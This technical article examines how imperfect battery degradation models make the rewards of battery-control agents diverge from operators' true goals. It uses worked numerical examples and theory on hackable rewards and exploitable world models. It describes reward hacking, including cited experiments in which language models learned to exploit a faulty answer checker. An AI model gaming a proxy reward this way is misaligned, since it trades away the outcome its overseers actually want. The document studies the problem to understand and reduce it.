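# Reward Misspecification from Imperfect Degradation Models

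## What a battery controller is rewarded for and what it cannot measure

A grid battery earns money by charging when electricity is cheap and discharging when it is expensive, but this use also wears it out. The software that controls the battery has to weigh the income against the wear. A meter records the income, but no instrument can measure the wear from a single charge or discharge, so the software estimates it with a degradation model, which is a formula, simulator or learned predictor of the lasting damage caused by use and time. When the model is wrong, the software optimizes for a different goal from the operator's. AI safety researchers call this general problem reward misspecification. Batteries are a useful example because a laboratory can eventually measure how much capacity a battery actually lost.

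### The controller as an agent

*Health feature extraction from battery energy storage system field fault data* (2026) describes an ordinary day at one such installation. The battery modules charge from solar power, at an average rate that would fill an empty battery in about six hours, and stop at a preset limit, typically 80% or 90% full. They rest, discharge to the grid until less than 5% is left, and then rest again for about twelve hours. A controller could change almost every step of this routine, including how full and how fast to charge the modules, when to sell the energy, and how long to leave the modules full. Most of these choices affect both income and wear.

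In reinforcement learning, the controller is an agent, meaning any system that picks actions to maximise a stated objective. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Subramanya, Sierla and Vyatkin (2022) describe the usual scheme in *Exploiting Battery Storages With Reinforcement Learning*. The battery and its surroundings form an environment. The agent acts on the environment and receives a description of the new situation and a number, the reward. Over many trials, the agent shifts towards the actions that brought high rewards. The operator wants to maximise the true reward, which counts the wear that really occurs, but a computer can only provide a proxy reward, calculated from quantities available at the time.

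Some controllers plan rather than learn by trial. Xia, Schiele and colleagues (2026), in *Lifetime Profit-Maximising Co-optimisation of Multi-Service Stacking for Battery Storage*, use an optimiser that computes the most profitable schedule for the next two days, carries out the first day, and then computes again. Such a planner shares the problem with a trained agent, because both maximise a stated objective and have no other information about what the operator wants.

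### How a battery ages

State of charge (SoC) is the charge a battery holds as a fraction of its present capacity. State of health (SoH) is that present capacity as a fraction of the capacity when new. SoC rises and falls daily, while SoH declines over years. By convention, a battery reaches the end of its life at 80% SoH. Xia and colleagues trace this threshold to manufacturers' warranties and to the faster, less predictable fade that tends to begin around that point. An operator can therefore use up about twenty percentage points of capacity, and the economic question is which uses of the battery are worth that loss.

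Engineers divide capacity loss into calendar ageing and cycle ageing. Calendar ageing happens as time passes, and it depends mainly on temperature and on the SoC at which the battery sits. Cycle ageing comes from charging and discharging, and it depends on how fast, how deeply and how often the battery cycles. Engineers usually measure use in full equivalent cycles, each a charge throughput equal to one complete charge and discharge. This unit does not account for depth. One swing from full to empty and back makes one full equivalent cycle, and so do ten swings of ten percentage points each, but the two patterns can do quite different damage. *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning* (Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues, 2026) follows the common practice of pairing up the peaks and troughs in the SoC record with an algorithm called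 rainflow counting, then adding for each resulting cycle an amount of damage that rises exponentially with its depth.

*Review of State-of-the-Art Degradation Models for Lithium-Ion Batteries* (Tiwari, Rao and Basaran, 2026) describes two physical mechanisms that matter here. One is the growth of a film on the anode, the negative electrode, which is usually graphite. On the first charge, the liquid electrolyte reacts at the anode's surface and forms this thin film, called the solid electrolyte interphase or SEI. The film protects the anode from further reaction, but forming it uses up lithium and reduces capacity by about 10%. The film then keeps growing slowly, even when the battery is not in use, and heat speeds the growth. A high SoC also seems to increase capacity loss. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Battery health reporting fails independent validation across manufacturers*, followed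 1,114 electric cars for about a year. In three groups of Korean models, the cars that spent the most time at high SoC had 2–5% less capacity than those that spent the least. The data are observational, but the pattern agrees with laboratory chemistry.

Fast charging can cause lithium plating. If lithium ions arrive at the graphite anode faster than it can absorb them, some settle on its surface as metal. Part of this metal dissolves again during discharge. The rest loses electrical contact or reacts with the electrolyte, which permanently reduces the cell's capacity. Metal that grows into needles can also short-circuit the cell. Low temperatures, high charging rates and a high SoC all make plating more likely. In the laboratory, a reference electrode inside the cell can show when the anode is close to plating, but *Filter-Augmented Reinforcement Learning for Battery Fast Charging* (Yuan,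 Li and Zou, 2026) points out that such an invasive set-up is impractical in commercial batteries.

### Why the wear is hidden

A single action causes very little capacity loss. Researchers at RWTH Aachen University measured 21 home batteries over periods of up to eight years and found an average loss of 2–3 percentage points of capacity a year, according to SolarQuotes' *EV And Home Battery Health-Checks Encouraging*. That is less than 0.01 percentage points a day, spread across every charge, discharge and hour of rest. These were early home systems, and a grid battery's rate will differ, but probably not by enough to let anyone detect a single day's wear. When Park and colleagues measured the same car repeatedly in the field, the readings varied by 5–7%, equivalent to about two years or more of ageing at the home batteries' rate.

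Measuring SoH reliably requires a full check-up test. In *The importance of degradation mode analysis in parameterising lifetime prediction models*, Li, Kirkaldy and colleagues (2025) completely discharge the cell at a rate that would empty a new one in ten hours, then calculate SoH by dividing the charge obtained by the result of the first test. A grid battery cannot trade during such a test, so its operator has good reason to run one rarely. The result then comes months after most of the decisions that affected it, as a single number for thousands of them. In *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Degradation-aware Market Participation of Battery Energy Storage Systems*, Holtorf and Shin (2026) contrast this delay with income, which arrives within minutes to hours, and note that reinforcement learning performs poorly with such long delays.

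Between check-ups, software infers SoH from voltage, current and temperature. Operators generally keep batteries within conservative limits, so the data seldom cover the full voltage range. Estimating SoH relative to the rated capacity therefore requires extrapolation, which *Estimating the Health and State of Charge of Each Cell* (2026) warns is prone to systematic error. A different charging rate or voltage window also shifts the signals the software uses to estimate ageing, so a change in policy can look like a change in battery health.

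It is less certain how inaccurate the estimates are in practice, but the evidence from cars is discouraging. Park and colleagues compared the SoH that each car reported with the charge its battery accepted over a fixed voltage range during slow charging. Among small commercial vans and trucks, the most and least heavily used quarters differed by 24.7% in measured capacity but by only 0.4 percentage points in reported SoH. The highest correlation between reported SoH and measured capacity for any car model was 0.62, among 19 selected cars, and it vanished in the unfiltered sample of 63. The charge measurement is an indirect benchmark, although it tracked true capacity well in a laboratory test of one of the cell types. A car's controller may also use a more accurate figure than the one it reports.

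Even a perfect record of capacity would not show which actions reduced it. Li and colleagues built three ageing models, with one, two and five physical mechanisms, and fitted them to the same cells. All three reproduced SoH with average errors below 0.9%, and neither SoH nor resistance could be used to choose between them. The simplest model attributed all the degradation to SEI growth and predicted no loss of electrode material, although the cells had lost some. Under a different pattern of use, with cells cycled only between 85% and 100% SoC, the two simpler models underestimated the degradation. The five-mechanism model did better, though it too failed at 10 °C. This weakness especially affects a controller, because its task is to change the pattern of use.

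### Three places where a model enters

An imperfect degradation model affects the reward most obviously through the wear cost. Many of the studies in the 2022 review by Subramanya and colleagues used crude stand-ins for wear, such as a penalty for leaving a permitted SoC range or for straying from a reference level. Xia and colleagues instead estimate the capacity lost in each interval, using simplified curves that relate calendar ageing to SoC and cycle ageing to throughput. Rainflow counting assigns damage only when a cycle closes, so an agent rewarded on that basis would receive no wear penalty at most steps. Srinivasa and colleagues therefore penalise the agent at every step for moving further from the last turning point of the SoC curve, a proxy they describe as "correlated with, but not identical to" cycle-based degradation. They apply the full rainflow count only after training, as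 a judge model, meaning the more detailed model that a simulation study uses in place of a real battery to score a policy. This judge model leaves out temperature and calendar ageing.

A model also supplies the SoH estimate that the agent receives as an input. An old battery needs gentler treatment than a new one, so a good policy depends on SoH. In the fast-charging controller of Yuan and colleagues, the estimate also determines the voltage above which the reward penalises the agent for the risk of plating. An error in the estimate therefore distorts both the agent's information about the battery and its reward.

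Learning by trial on real batteries would take years and ruin many of them, so Yuan and colleagues train their agent in simulations of a commercial cell's whole life. Other simulators are much simpler. According to Subramanya and colleagues, many authors compute the change in SoC from power and a constant efficiency, and leave the chemistry out. If a simulator omits plating, an agent can charge hard in training without the plating this can cause in a real cell. And if the same degradation model drives both the simulator and the reward, no amount of training can reveal that model's errors.

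### The reward and the factors that can be wrong

Most of these designs come down to one expression:

proxy reward = revenue − price of wear × estimated capacity loss

Xia and colleagues spread the battery's value over the capacity it can lose before the end of its life. With end of life set at 80% SoH, each percentage point of estimated loss reduces the agent's reward by a twentieth of that value.

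Errors in the revenue term tend to come to light quickly, because the market settles its accounts. The price of wear can be wrong even when the loss is exactly right, since it rests on assumptions about what future capacity is worth. The estimated loss can go wrong in several ways:

- **Coverage.** The model may omit a kind of ageing. Of the eleven earlier studies that Xia and colleagues compare, three account for both cycle and calendar ageing, five for cycle ageing only, and three for neither.
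- **Shape.** The model may have the wrong curve for how loss depends on depth, charging rate, SoC or temperature.
- **Inputs.** The curve may be right and the SoC, SoH or temperature fed into it wrong.
- **Unit.** Lost capacity is not quite the same as lost energy, which is what the operator sells. The difference can put predictions of a storage system's lifetime off by up to 15%, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Using energy fade, not capacity fade, can more accurately predict how long* (2026).

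These faults fit a classification that Pan and colleagues proposed in 2022 and that *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats. A wrong price is a misweighting error, because the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong weights. Counting throughput in place of damage is an ontological error, because the reward uses one quantity as a substitute for another. Leaving out calendar ageing is perhaps a scope error, because the reward covers only part of what matters.

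Random errors in the estimate partly cancel over thousands of decisions, but a systematic error rewards the agent for the same mistake every time. If the model understates wear, the battery wears out early. If it overstates wear, the battery may stand idle when prices are best. Holtorf and Shin cite figures for Texas and Australia in which two-hour batteries earned nearly half their revenue on the top 10% of days. Such errors also distort financial plans. Chundru, Rajakumar Deshpande and Gankov (2026), in *Advances in Battery Energy Storage Management*, argue that a state-of-health (SoH) estimate only a few percentage points too optimistic postpones the expected replacement, inflates the expected revenue, and can make a losing project look profitable.

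### Terms from AI safety

Reward misspecification is a difference between the proxy and true reward that can change which policy ranks higher. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey concerned with language models, also uses the ordering of policies as the test. A proxy that states every sum in cents instead of euros is not misspecified, because multiplying every reward by 100 leaves the ranking unchanged.

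Reward hacking is raising the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. A battery agent does this when it finds a pattern of use whose wear the degradation model underestimates, and trades more in that pattern than the real wear justifies. This can result from ordinary reward maximisation, without any intent to cheat.

Model exploitation means preferring a policy because an incorrect model of the world's dynamics overestimates its value. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats it as the counterpart of reward hacking and gives formal definitions. For a battery, a faulty wear cost is reward misspecification, while a faulty simulator can lead to model exploitation. A wrong SoH estimate is an error about the battery's current condition, and it becomes reward misspecification to the extent that the reward depends on it.

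Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it is optimised. A degradation model that predicts wear well while operators choose schedules for other reasons may predict it badly once an agent chooses schedules for their low predicted wear.

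## When an error in the wear estimate changes the best action

An agent picks the action with the highest estimated net value, so only the differences between estimates affect its choice. If a degradation model overstates the wear from every schedule by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. If it understates the wear from only one schedule, and that schedule is worse than the best one, the agent switches to it whenever the error exceeds the gap in true net value between the two.

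### A battery that makes one cycle a day

In this hypothetical example, a battery makes one cycle a day of depth d, where d ranges from 0 (idle) to 1 (full to empty and back). The cycle earns 10d euros and causes 8d² euros of true wear, so wear rises faster than earnings as cycles get deeper. The true reward is 10d − 8d². Extra depth earns at a rate of 10 and costs at a rate of 16d, so the reward is highest where the two are equal, at d = 0.625. At that depth the battery earns €6.25 a day and loses €3.125 to wear, which leaves €3.125.

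Suppose the degradation model adds €3 to every day's wear, whether or not the battery runs. Modellers usually summarise accuracy by the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error, which here is €3. The forecast profit of about 13 cents a day is far too low and might put an investor off buying the battery. But the €3 charge is the same whatever the agent does, so the agent still chooses 0.625. If the model added the charge only on days of use, the error would no longer be constant, and a charge above €3.125 would keep the battery idle.

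Now suppose the model charges a fixed price per unit of throughput, so the estimated wear is a straight line through the origin. For depths spread evenly from 0 to 1, the line that best fits the true curve is 6d. Its RMS error is only about 0.89. Yet the proxy reward becomes 10d − 6d = 4d, which keeps rising with depth, so the agent cycles fully every day. It nets €2, 36% less than the optimum.

The table compares these estimates with others that come up below.

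| Estimated wear | RMS error | Depth chosen | True net value (€ a day) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8d² (correct) | 0 | 0.625 | 3.125 | 0% |
| 8d² + 3 | 3.00 | 0.625 | 3.125 | 0% |
| 8d² + d | 0.58 | 0.5625 | 3.09 | 1% |
| 6d | 0.89 | 1 | 2.00 | 36% |
| 4d² | 1.79 | 1 | 2.00 | 36% |
| 16d² | 3.58 | 0.3125 | 2.34 | 25% |
| 12d | 3.58 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Average accuracy is the wrong test for a model that will guide an agent's decisions. The last two wear estimates have the same RMS error, but one reduces profit by a quarter and the other eliminates it.

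*Improving optimal control of grid-connected lithium-ion batteries* (Reniers, Mulder and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar result from a simulation. Against ageing experiments, one model had an average error of 5.6% of initial capacity and a cruder one 11.2%. Over a simulated year, the controller using the more accurate model made a profit of €10.47, while the one using the cruder model made €39.63. The more accurate model overestimated early wear, so its controller kept the battery almost idle. But on the only set of cycling tests used to check both models, their errors were practically equal, at 12.2%. The cruder model's controller also did better partly by luck, because its safety margins kept the battery away from high charge levels, where the model used to judge both controllers put most of the ageing.

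### Why a straight line gives all or nothing

Under a wear cost of kd, the proxy reward is (10 − k)d, which is highest at one end of the range, so any k below 10 produces full cycles and any k above 10 leaves the battery idle. With an estimate of 12d, the agent expects to lose €2 on a full cycle and a smaller amount on any shallower one, so it never runs the battery. Revising the estimate from 9.9d to 10.1d, a change of about 2%, switches the battery from full use to none. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial on fitting models to the decisions that depend on them, notes that the solutions of linear problems can jump between extreme points in this way. Simulated grid batteries have shown the same behaviour.

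Varying prices make the problem worse. On a day when a cycle earns only 7d, the best depth is about 0.44 and the best net value is €1.53. An agent that estimates the wear cost as 6d still calculates a profit, so it cycles fully and loses €1.

One fairly simple repair is to replace the single line with two straight pieces that meet the true curve at depths 0, 0.5 and 1. The estimated cost then rises at a rate of 4 up to half depth and 12 beyond it, so at a price of 10 the agent stops at 0.5 and loses only 4% of the best profit. Five equal pieces reduce the loss to about 0.2%. *Factoring the Cycle Aging Cost of Batteries Participating in Electricity Markets* (2017) proves that, for real cycle-ageing models, a piecewise-linear cost likewise comes closer to the rainflow-based benchmark as the number of segments grows. In its simulations with a year of actual market prices, pricing wear this way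 significantly improved the battery's profit and life expectancy.

### Errors of scale and slope

A model may have the right shape but the wrong scale. If it doubles the true wear, to 16d², the agent halves its depth to 0.3125 and nets €2.34. A model that multiplies the wear by s leads to a depth of 0.625/s and loses a fraction (1 − 1/s)² of the best profit, provided the battery can reach that depth. Underestimating wear by 20% loses 6.25% of the best profit, more than twice the 2.8% lost by overestimating it by 20%. The loss from underestimating wear can't exceed 36%, because the battery can't go deeper than a full cycle. With an estimate of 4d², for example, the agent would choose a depth of 1.25 but has to stop at 1.

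A slope error adds e·d to an otherwise correct estimate. The agent then maximises 10d − 8d² − ed and chooses a depth of (10 − e)/16, which differs from the best depth by e/16. The true reward is nearly flat around its peak, so a small error in depth loses little reward. Regret, the true reward lost by not following the best policy, is 8 × (e/16)² = e²/32. With e = 1, the estimated cost of extra depth at the optimum is 10% too high, and the operator loses about 3 cents a day, or 1% of the maximum reward. With e = 2, the loss is 4%. The formula holds for e between −6 and 10, the range in which the chosen depth stays between idle and full.

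Lee, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error*, prove a version of this for many simultaneous decisions. They show that the gradient of regret with respect to the estimated costs is the error in those costs, scaled down by the curvature of the objective and then projected onto the directions in which the constraints allow the decision to move. In the example, the curvature is 16 and the depth is unconstrained, so the gradient is e/16, and integrating it from zero gives a regret of e²/32. Any part of the error that points only in directions blocked by the constraints has no effect. For example, if a contract requires a battery to deliver a fixed amount of energy over an evening, overstating the wear per unit by the same amount in every hour cannot change the schedule.

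The theorem requires the objective to be curved and the same constraints to bind as the estimate changes. A linear wear cost has no curvature to scale the error down, which also explains why it produces jumps in the best action.

Mania, Tu and Recht (2019) find the same square law in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, which studies a standard class of control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. A controller that treats its estimated dynamics as exact performs worse than the optimal controller by an amount proportional to the square of the error in its parameter estimates.

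These results suggest that not every error in a degradation model is dangerous. In the example, if the estimate has roughly the right curvature and its slope near the best action is 10% off, the loss is around 1%, and a better model might not repay the cost of the extra ageing tests. Large losses come from errors that flatten the cost curve or push the agent to a limit.

### Random errors and lasting ones

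So far the error has been the same every day. If the estimate instead contains random noise that averages to zero at every depth, an agent that learns by trial over many days still settles at 0.625, only more slowly. The noise is harmless only to the extent that the agent averages it out before choosing, and a planner that acts on a fresh estimate each morning does not average it at all. If the planner's slope error is +2 or −2 with equal probability, it switches between depths of 0.5 and 0.75 and loses 12.5 cents a day, the same as with a constant error of 2.

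Averaging does not remove a systematic error, and the error acts as an incentive. With the estimate 6d, moving from a depth of 0.625 to a full cycle raises the proxy reward from 2.5 to 4 but lowers the true reward from 3.125 to 2. This is reward hacking, and each day of training reinforces the policy that received the inflated reward.

Even a small, local error can change an agent's choice. Suppose the model is exact except at depths from 0.9 to 1, where it understates the cost of wear by €1. Its RMS error is €0.32, and an operator who picked depths at random would encounter the error one day in ten. The agent moves to 0.9, encounters the error every day, and loses 19% of the profit. Cycling at 0.9 is actually about 60 cents worse than cycling at the agent's original depth, so the agent would not have moved if the understatement had been smaller than that. An agent that compares more schedules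 has more chances to find one whose wear the model understates.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) notes that an agent may seek out the few states in which a mostly accurate model is wrong, or it may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. The second problem occurs with the wear estimate 12d, because the battery stands idle and so produces no cycling data that could correct the estimate.

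The clearest controlled evidence that agents learn to seek out a fixed error comes from language models. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, rewarding each correct answer, and corrupted the program that checked the answers. Moderate random errors slowed training but made little difference to final performance. The researchers then made the checker accept any wrong answer within a set relative distance of the right one. By about step 50 of 500, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and the models stopped improving at a lower level than with clean training. When the researchers halved this tolerance zone and put all of it on one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the outcome was worse. They suggest that the one-sided zone steadily pushed the models towards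 overestimating or underestimating. A degradation model that always errs in the same direction would have a similar effect.

Wrongly rejecting good answers did less harm in these experiments. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the models learned to use another format and caught up. For a battery, this suggests that overestimating the wear from one pattern of use does little harm as long as a nearly equivalent pattern is available. The estimate 12d is so damaging because it makes every depth unattractive.

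Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, similarly conclude from 58 studies of language-model training that the structure of a reward error matters more than its rate. They also report that the tolerance for random error has limits. One model still scored 72% on a mathematics test after training in which the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, against 76% without errors, while another collapsed at 30%. When a false reward followed the behaviour that triggered it only half the time, the learner did not exploit it, because the behaviour earned too little reward. The percentages do not transfer to batteries, where the wear cost is continuous rather than simply right or wrong. The mechanism probably does transfer, since it requires only a learner and a reward that is wrong in predictable situations.

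### Terms the model leaves out

When a model omits a kind of wear, it assigns that wear a cost of zero, so any gain, however small, outweighs it. Suppose that charging the example battery early in the day saves 10 cents but leaves it full for hours, which adds €1 of calendar ageing. An agent whose model covers only cycle ageing will charge early every day, leaving the operator 90 cents a day worse off.

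An omission is harmless if the agent cannot influence the missing quantity. Leaving out the calendar ageing that would happen whatever the agent does is a constant error, like the €3 above. The part of calendar ageing that depends on the state of charge does affect which action is best, so a small omission there can do more harm than a large omission of the unavoidable part.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a designer who cares about several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, but gives the agent a reward that includes only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the agent could score higher by giving up a little of an omitted attribute to get more of a rewarded one.

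This outcome need not be bad. A second theorem gives the conditions under which optimising any incomplete reward must push the designer's utility below any chosen level. One condition is that the neglected attribute can fall far enough, but a battery's health can fall only so far. Operating limits restrict how fully it may be charged, and the most an operator can lose through wear is roughly the value of the battery plus whatever it would have earned.

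Reniers and colleagues conclude that the optimisation "only minimises the terms explicitly present", and simulations by Xia and colleagues support this. Of the six ageing formulations they compared, one that priced both calendar and cycle ageing earned the highest lifetime revenue, £5.32 million. Extending the battery's life did not always increase revenue, because skipping profitable trades can also make a battery last longer.

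### Use outside the range of the tests

A model can also fit its test data closely and be badly wrong under the conditions the agent chooses. Suppose a laboratory cycles the example battery only to depths of 0.5 or less. The best line through the origin over that range is 3d, with an RMS error of €0.22. At full depth, however, the line predicts €3 of wear when the true figure is €8, a much larger error than any the test data would have shown. The agent cycles fully, expecting to net €7 a day, and nets €2.

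Reniers and colleagues met this problem with a published ageing formula. Its RMS error was 3.1% of initial capacity on cycling data from the study that produced it, but 12.2% on cycling data from another project. The formula relies on the mean voltage of a cycle, and the new tests were all centred on half charge, so it predicted almost the same ageing for shallow and deep cycles. It also overestimated early wear so much that the optimiser would not have used the battery at all, so the researchers divided its ageing parameters by five before running their simulation.

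Standard laboratory tests differ from real use in other ways too. *Dynamic cycling enhances battery lifetime*, published in *Nature Energy*, compared the usual constant-current discharge with profiles that imitate driving. The constant-current tests underestimated lifetime by up to 38% relative to almost all the dynamic profiles, and Geslin, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeat this figure in an *Erratum*. If a wear estimate based on such tests overstated wear by a similar amount, say a factor of 1.4, the example battery would cycle too shallowly and lose about 8% of its profit. That assumes the error is the same for every pattern of use. An error that varied with the pattern could also change which pattern looked best.

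*Quantifying the Gap Between Laboratory Battery Test Patterns and Field Duty Profiles* (2026) compares laboratory cells with cars on the road. Cells of a similar chemistry kept 81% of their capacity under standard cycling and 87% under a driving profile. The cars had a median state of health of 89% and varied visibly around it. These percentages are hard to compare because the batteries did not necessarily do equal amounts of work. The variation among the cars matters more for a controller, because it reflects differences in charging range, intensity and history that no single test pattern reproduces.

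A faulty simulator can take an agent to states that do not exist, where a correct reward formula does not help. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, demonstrated this with a simple shooting game in which explosions on the screen indicated hits. A learned simulator could not reproduce the shape of the explosions. The true reward rule recognized only explosions of exactly the right shape, which never appeared in the simulated games, so the planner had no reason to shoot. With a reward model trained on the simulator's flawed images, the planner performed about as well as it did with a perfect simulator. Similarly, a correct wear formula for a battery can still mislead an agent if the simulator produces temperatures or voltages that a real cell would never reach. Correcting one of two faulty models therefore does not guarantee better decisions.

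### The best predictor and the best policy

No straight line can represent wear that accelerates with depth, so the linear models in the example form what statisticians call a misspecified family, one that does not contain the truth. Within this family, the line 8d earns more than the best-fitting line, 6d, even though its RMS error is 1.46 against 0.89. An agent with a linear cost can only run a full cycle or stay idle. A full cycle truly costs €8, so the agent should run one whenever the day's price exceeds 8, which is the rule that 8d produces. On the day with a price of 7, this rule keeps the battery idle and avoids the loss of €1. At a price of 10 the two lines do equally badly, and only a curved model would help.

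Liu gives a similar example with two roads. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on conditions such as the weather, summarised in a number x. The best choice changes at about x = 1. A least-squares line fits the cost data well but puts the change at x = 4, so a driver who relies on it takes the wrong road whenever x is between 1 and 4. Another line fits much worse but puts the change at the right point. Liu adds that data from around that point are the most useful. For a battery, this would mean testing wear near the depths where the gain from extra use roughly equals the cost of the wear. When the family of models does contain the truth, ordinary fitting can learn from the data more efficiently than fitting for decisions. For the example battery, ordinary fitting of a quadratic wear curve to good data would recover 8d².

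Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues (2013) met the same problem in robotics. In *Reinforcement learning with misspecified model classes*, they hinged a flat plate to a motorised cart in a channel of flowing water. The controller had to keep the plate pointing upstream, which is an unstable position. They used a textbook model of a pole on a cart, with three adjustable parameters and no description of the water. After about 45 minutes of recorded data, the parameters that best predicted the motion gave a controller that kept the plate pointing upstream for less than a second on average. They then searched the same three parameters for the values whose controller had the highest estimated reward. That controller held the plate in position for the full ten seconds in all ten trials.

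Joseph and colleagues simulated a car that had to climb out of a valley. The training data included a second valley with different dynamics, which a good policy would never visit. The best-fitting model was a compromise between the dynamics of the two valleys, and the policy derived from it never reached the goal. Ageing tests at depths or temperatures that a controller will avoid could distort a simple wear model in the same way.

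*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) gave the problem its current name. Its experiments showed that accurate next-step predictions do not always come with good control. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys several families of remedies that have appeared since.

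Choosing a model by the reward it leads to is harder for a battery than for a plate in a water channel. Joseph and colleagues could calculate the reward of any recorded motion from the positions of the plate and cart. To compare wear models by their true reward, a battery operator would need either full capacity tests under several policies or a way to measure the slope of the wear directly, as engineers do when they correct the models used to run chemical plants.

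## What has been proved about wrong rewards and wrong models

The depth-of-cycle example showed that some errors in a wear estimate are harmless and others cause large losses. Theorists have asked more generally whether a wrong reward, or a wrong model of the world, can ever be safe to optimise, whatever policy the agent ends up with. The answer is mostly no, but the proofs rely on a very strict definition of safety. For a battery, results that bound the loss an error can cause are more useful.

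### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if some policy earns more proxy reward than another but less true reward. Otherwise the two are unhackable, and switching to a policy with more proxy reward never lowers the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still give equal scores to policies whose true rewards differ, because the definition ignores ties.

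Their example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each room is worth 1, a proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. Rewarding every room equally can also fail. A reward of 1 per room reverses no ranking if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen, although they are worth only 2.5. A wear model that counts cycles but ignores their depth has the same flaw whenever one deep cycle does more damage than two shallow ones.

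The robot has only eight policies. Most agents have infinitely many, because they can choose actions at random and adjust the probabilities by any amount. A set of such policies is open if every small enough change to the action probabilities gives another policy in the set. Skalse and colleagues prove that if a set of policies contains an open set, two rewards are hackable on it unless they rank all its policies identically or one of them gives every policy in it the same score.

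The proof is geometric. A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its value is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. Every policy is a point in a space of visit counts, and every reward is a uniform slope across that space. If two rewards slope in different directions, some step from any point raises the value under one reward and lowers it under the other, and in an open set, a small enough step of this kind stays inside the set. If the rewards slope in the same direction, no such step exists, and they rank every policy identically.

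Considering only sensible policies doesn't help. Skalse and colleagues show that the set of policies within any fixed margin of the optimum contains an open set. The set of nearly deterministic policies, such as those that choose one action with at least 99% probability in every state, also contains one.

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) lists three kinds of change to a reward that leave every ranking intact, all taken from earlier work. A designer can multiply the reward by a positive constant, or move reward between the possible outcomes of an action as long as the expected reward stays the same. The third change is potential shaping, which adds reward terms that cancel out over time. For example, a battery agent could receive a reward for the energy in store and lose that reward, adjusted for discounting, as the energy leaves. The constant €3 error in the depth-of-cycle example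 is a simple case of potential shaping. The errors of a real degradation model are very unlikely to consist only of these changes, so practically every degradation model gives a hackable reward.

The result is more positive for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues set out to prove that, for any true reward and any such set, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither equivalent to the true reward nor the same for every policy. Their argument gradually changes the true reward into its opposite. This eventually reverses every ranking, so at some point a first pair of policies must tie. At that point, the reward no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it has not reversed the ranking of any pair.

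*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* found in 2026 that this proof needs one more condition: the visit counts must not all lie on a single line. Suppose a battery has three policies: never run a full cycle, run one on a random half of days, and run one every day. The middle policy is a blend of the other two, so any reward either ranks the three in one order or its reverse, or ties them all. The first tie in the proof then removes every distinction between them. The correction is small, because most sets of policies meet the condition.

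Even the corrected theorem proves only that some safe simplification exists, which is no reason to think that a particular degradation model is one. There can also be few safe simplifications to choose from. In a tiny environment with four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a proxy could ignore only one of the six differences between policies without ignoring them all. The practical advantage of a finite set of policies is that an operator who restricts the agent to a handful of schedules can test every one of them on real cells.

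### Exploitable models of the world

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to transition models, which predict how the world changes after each action. Two transition models are exploitable if, under the same reward, some policy scores higher than another in one model and lower in the other.

A hypothetical battery can run on one of two schedules. On the gentle schedule, it earns €3 a day and lasts 4,000 days, for a total of €12,000. On the hard schedule, it earns €4 a day but lasts 2,800 days, for a total of €11,200. A simulator that has the correct daily revenue but understates the wear from the hard schedule by 10% predicts a life of about 3,111 days and earnings of €12,444. An agent trained in this simulator chooses the hard schedule, and the operator earns €800 less than on the gentle one.

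The main theorem for transition models matches the one for rewards. On any policy set that contains an open set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's value is not a linear function of the transition probabilities, so the paper's proof uses gradients instead of the geometric argument used for rewards.

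The gradient of a value function points in the direction of policy change that raises the value fastest. If the gradients under the true and wrong models point in different directions at some policy in the open set, some small change to that policy raises its value under one model and lowers it under the other. The policies before and after that change form an exploitable pair. Otherwise, the gradients point the same way wherever neither is zero. In a finite problem, the value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so agreement across a small region extends to the whole space. The two models would then rank all policies identically, which the theorem excludes. The same argument works for two rewards, so the theorem of Skalse and colleagues follows as a special case.

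Every case of model exploitation has a counterpart in reward hacking. Given two policies that a wrong model misranks, the paper constructs a reward that is higher for whatever the overrated policy does more often than the other. This reward reverses the true ranking even when the model of the world is correct. The battery with two schedules is a more natural example. Suppose the operator values the battery's whole life at €12,000 and deducts from each day's earnings the value of the share used that day. The gentle schedule then nets zero and the hard one loses €0.29 a day. If the reward understates the hard schedule's wear by 10%, that schedule appears to earn €0.14 a day, and the agent chooses it even with a correct simulator.

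The reverse does not hold. If neither the reward nor the policies' choice of action depends on the state, an error in predicting future states cannot change how the policies rank, but an error in the reward still can. The depth-of-cycle example is such a case, since the battery runs to the same depth every day and its profit depends only on that depth.

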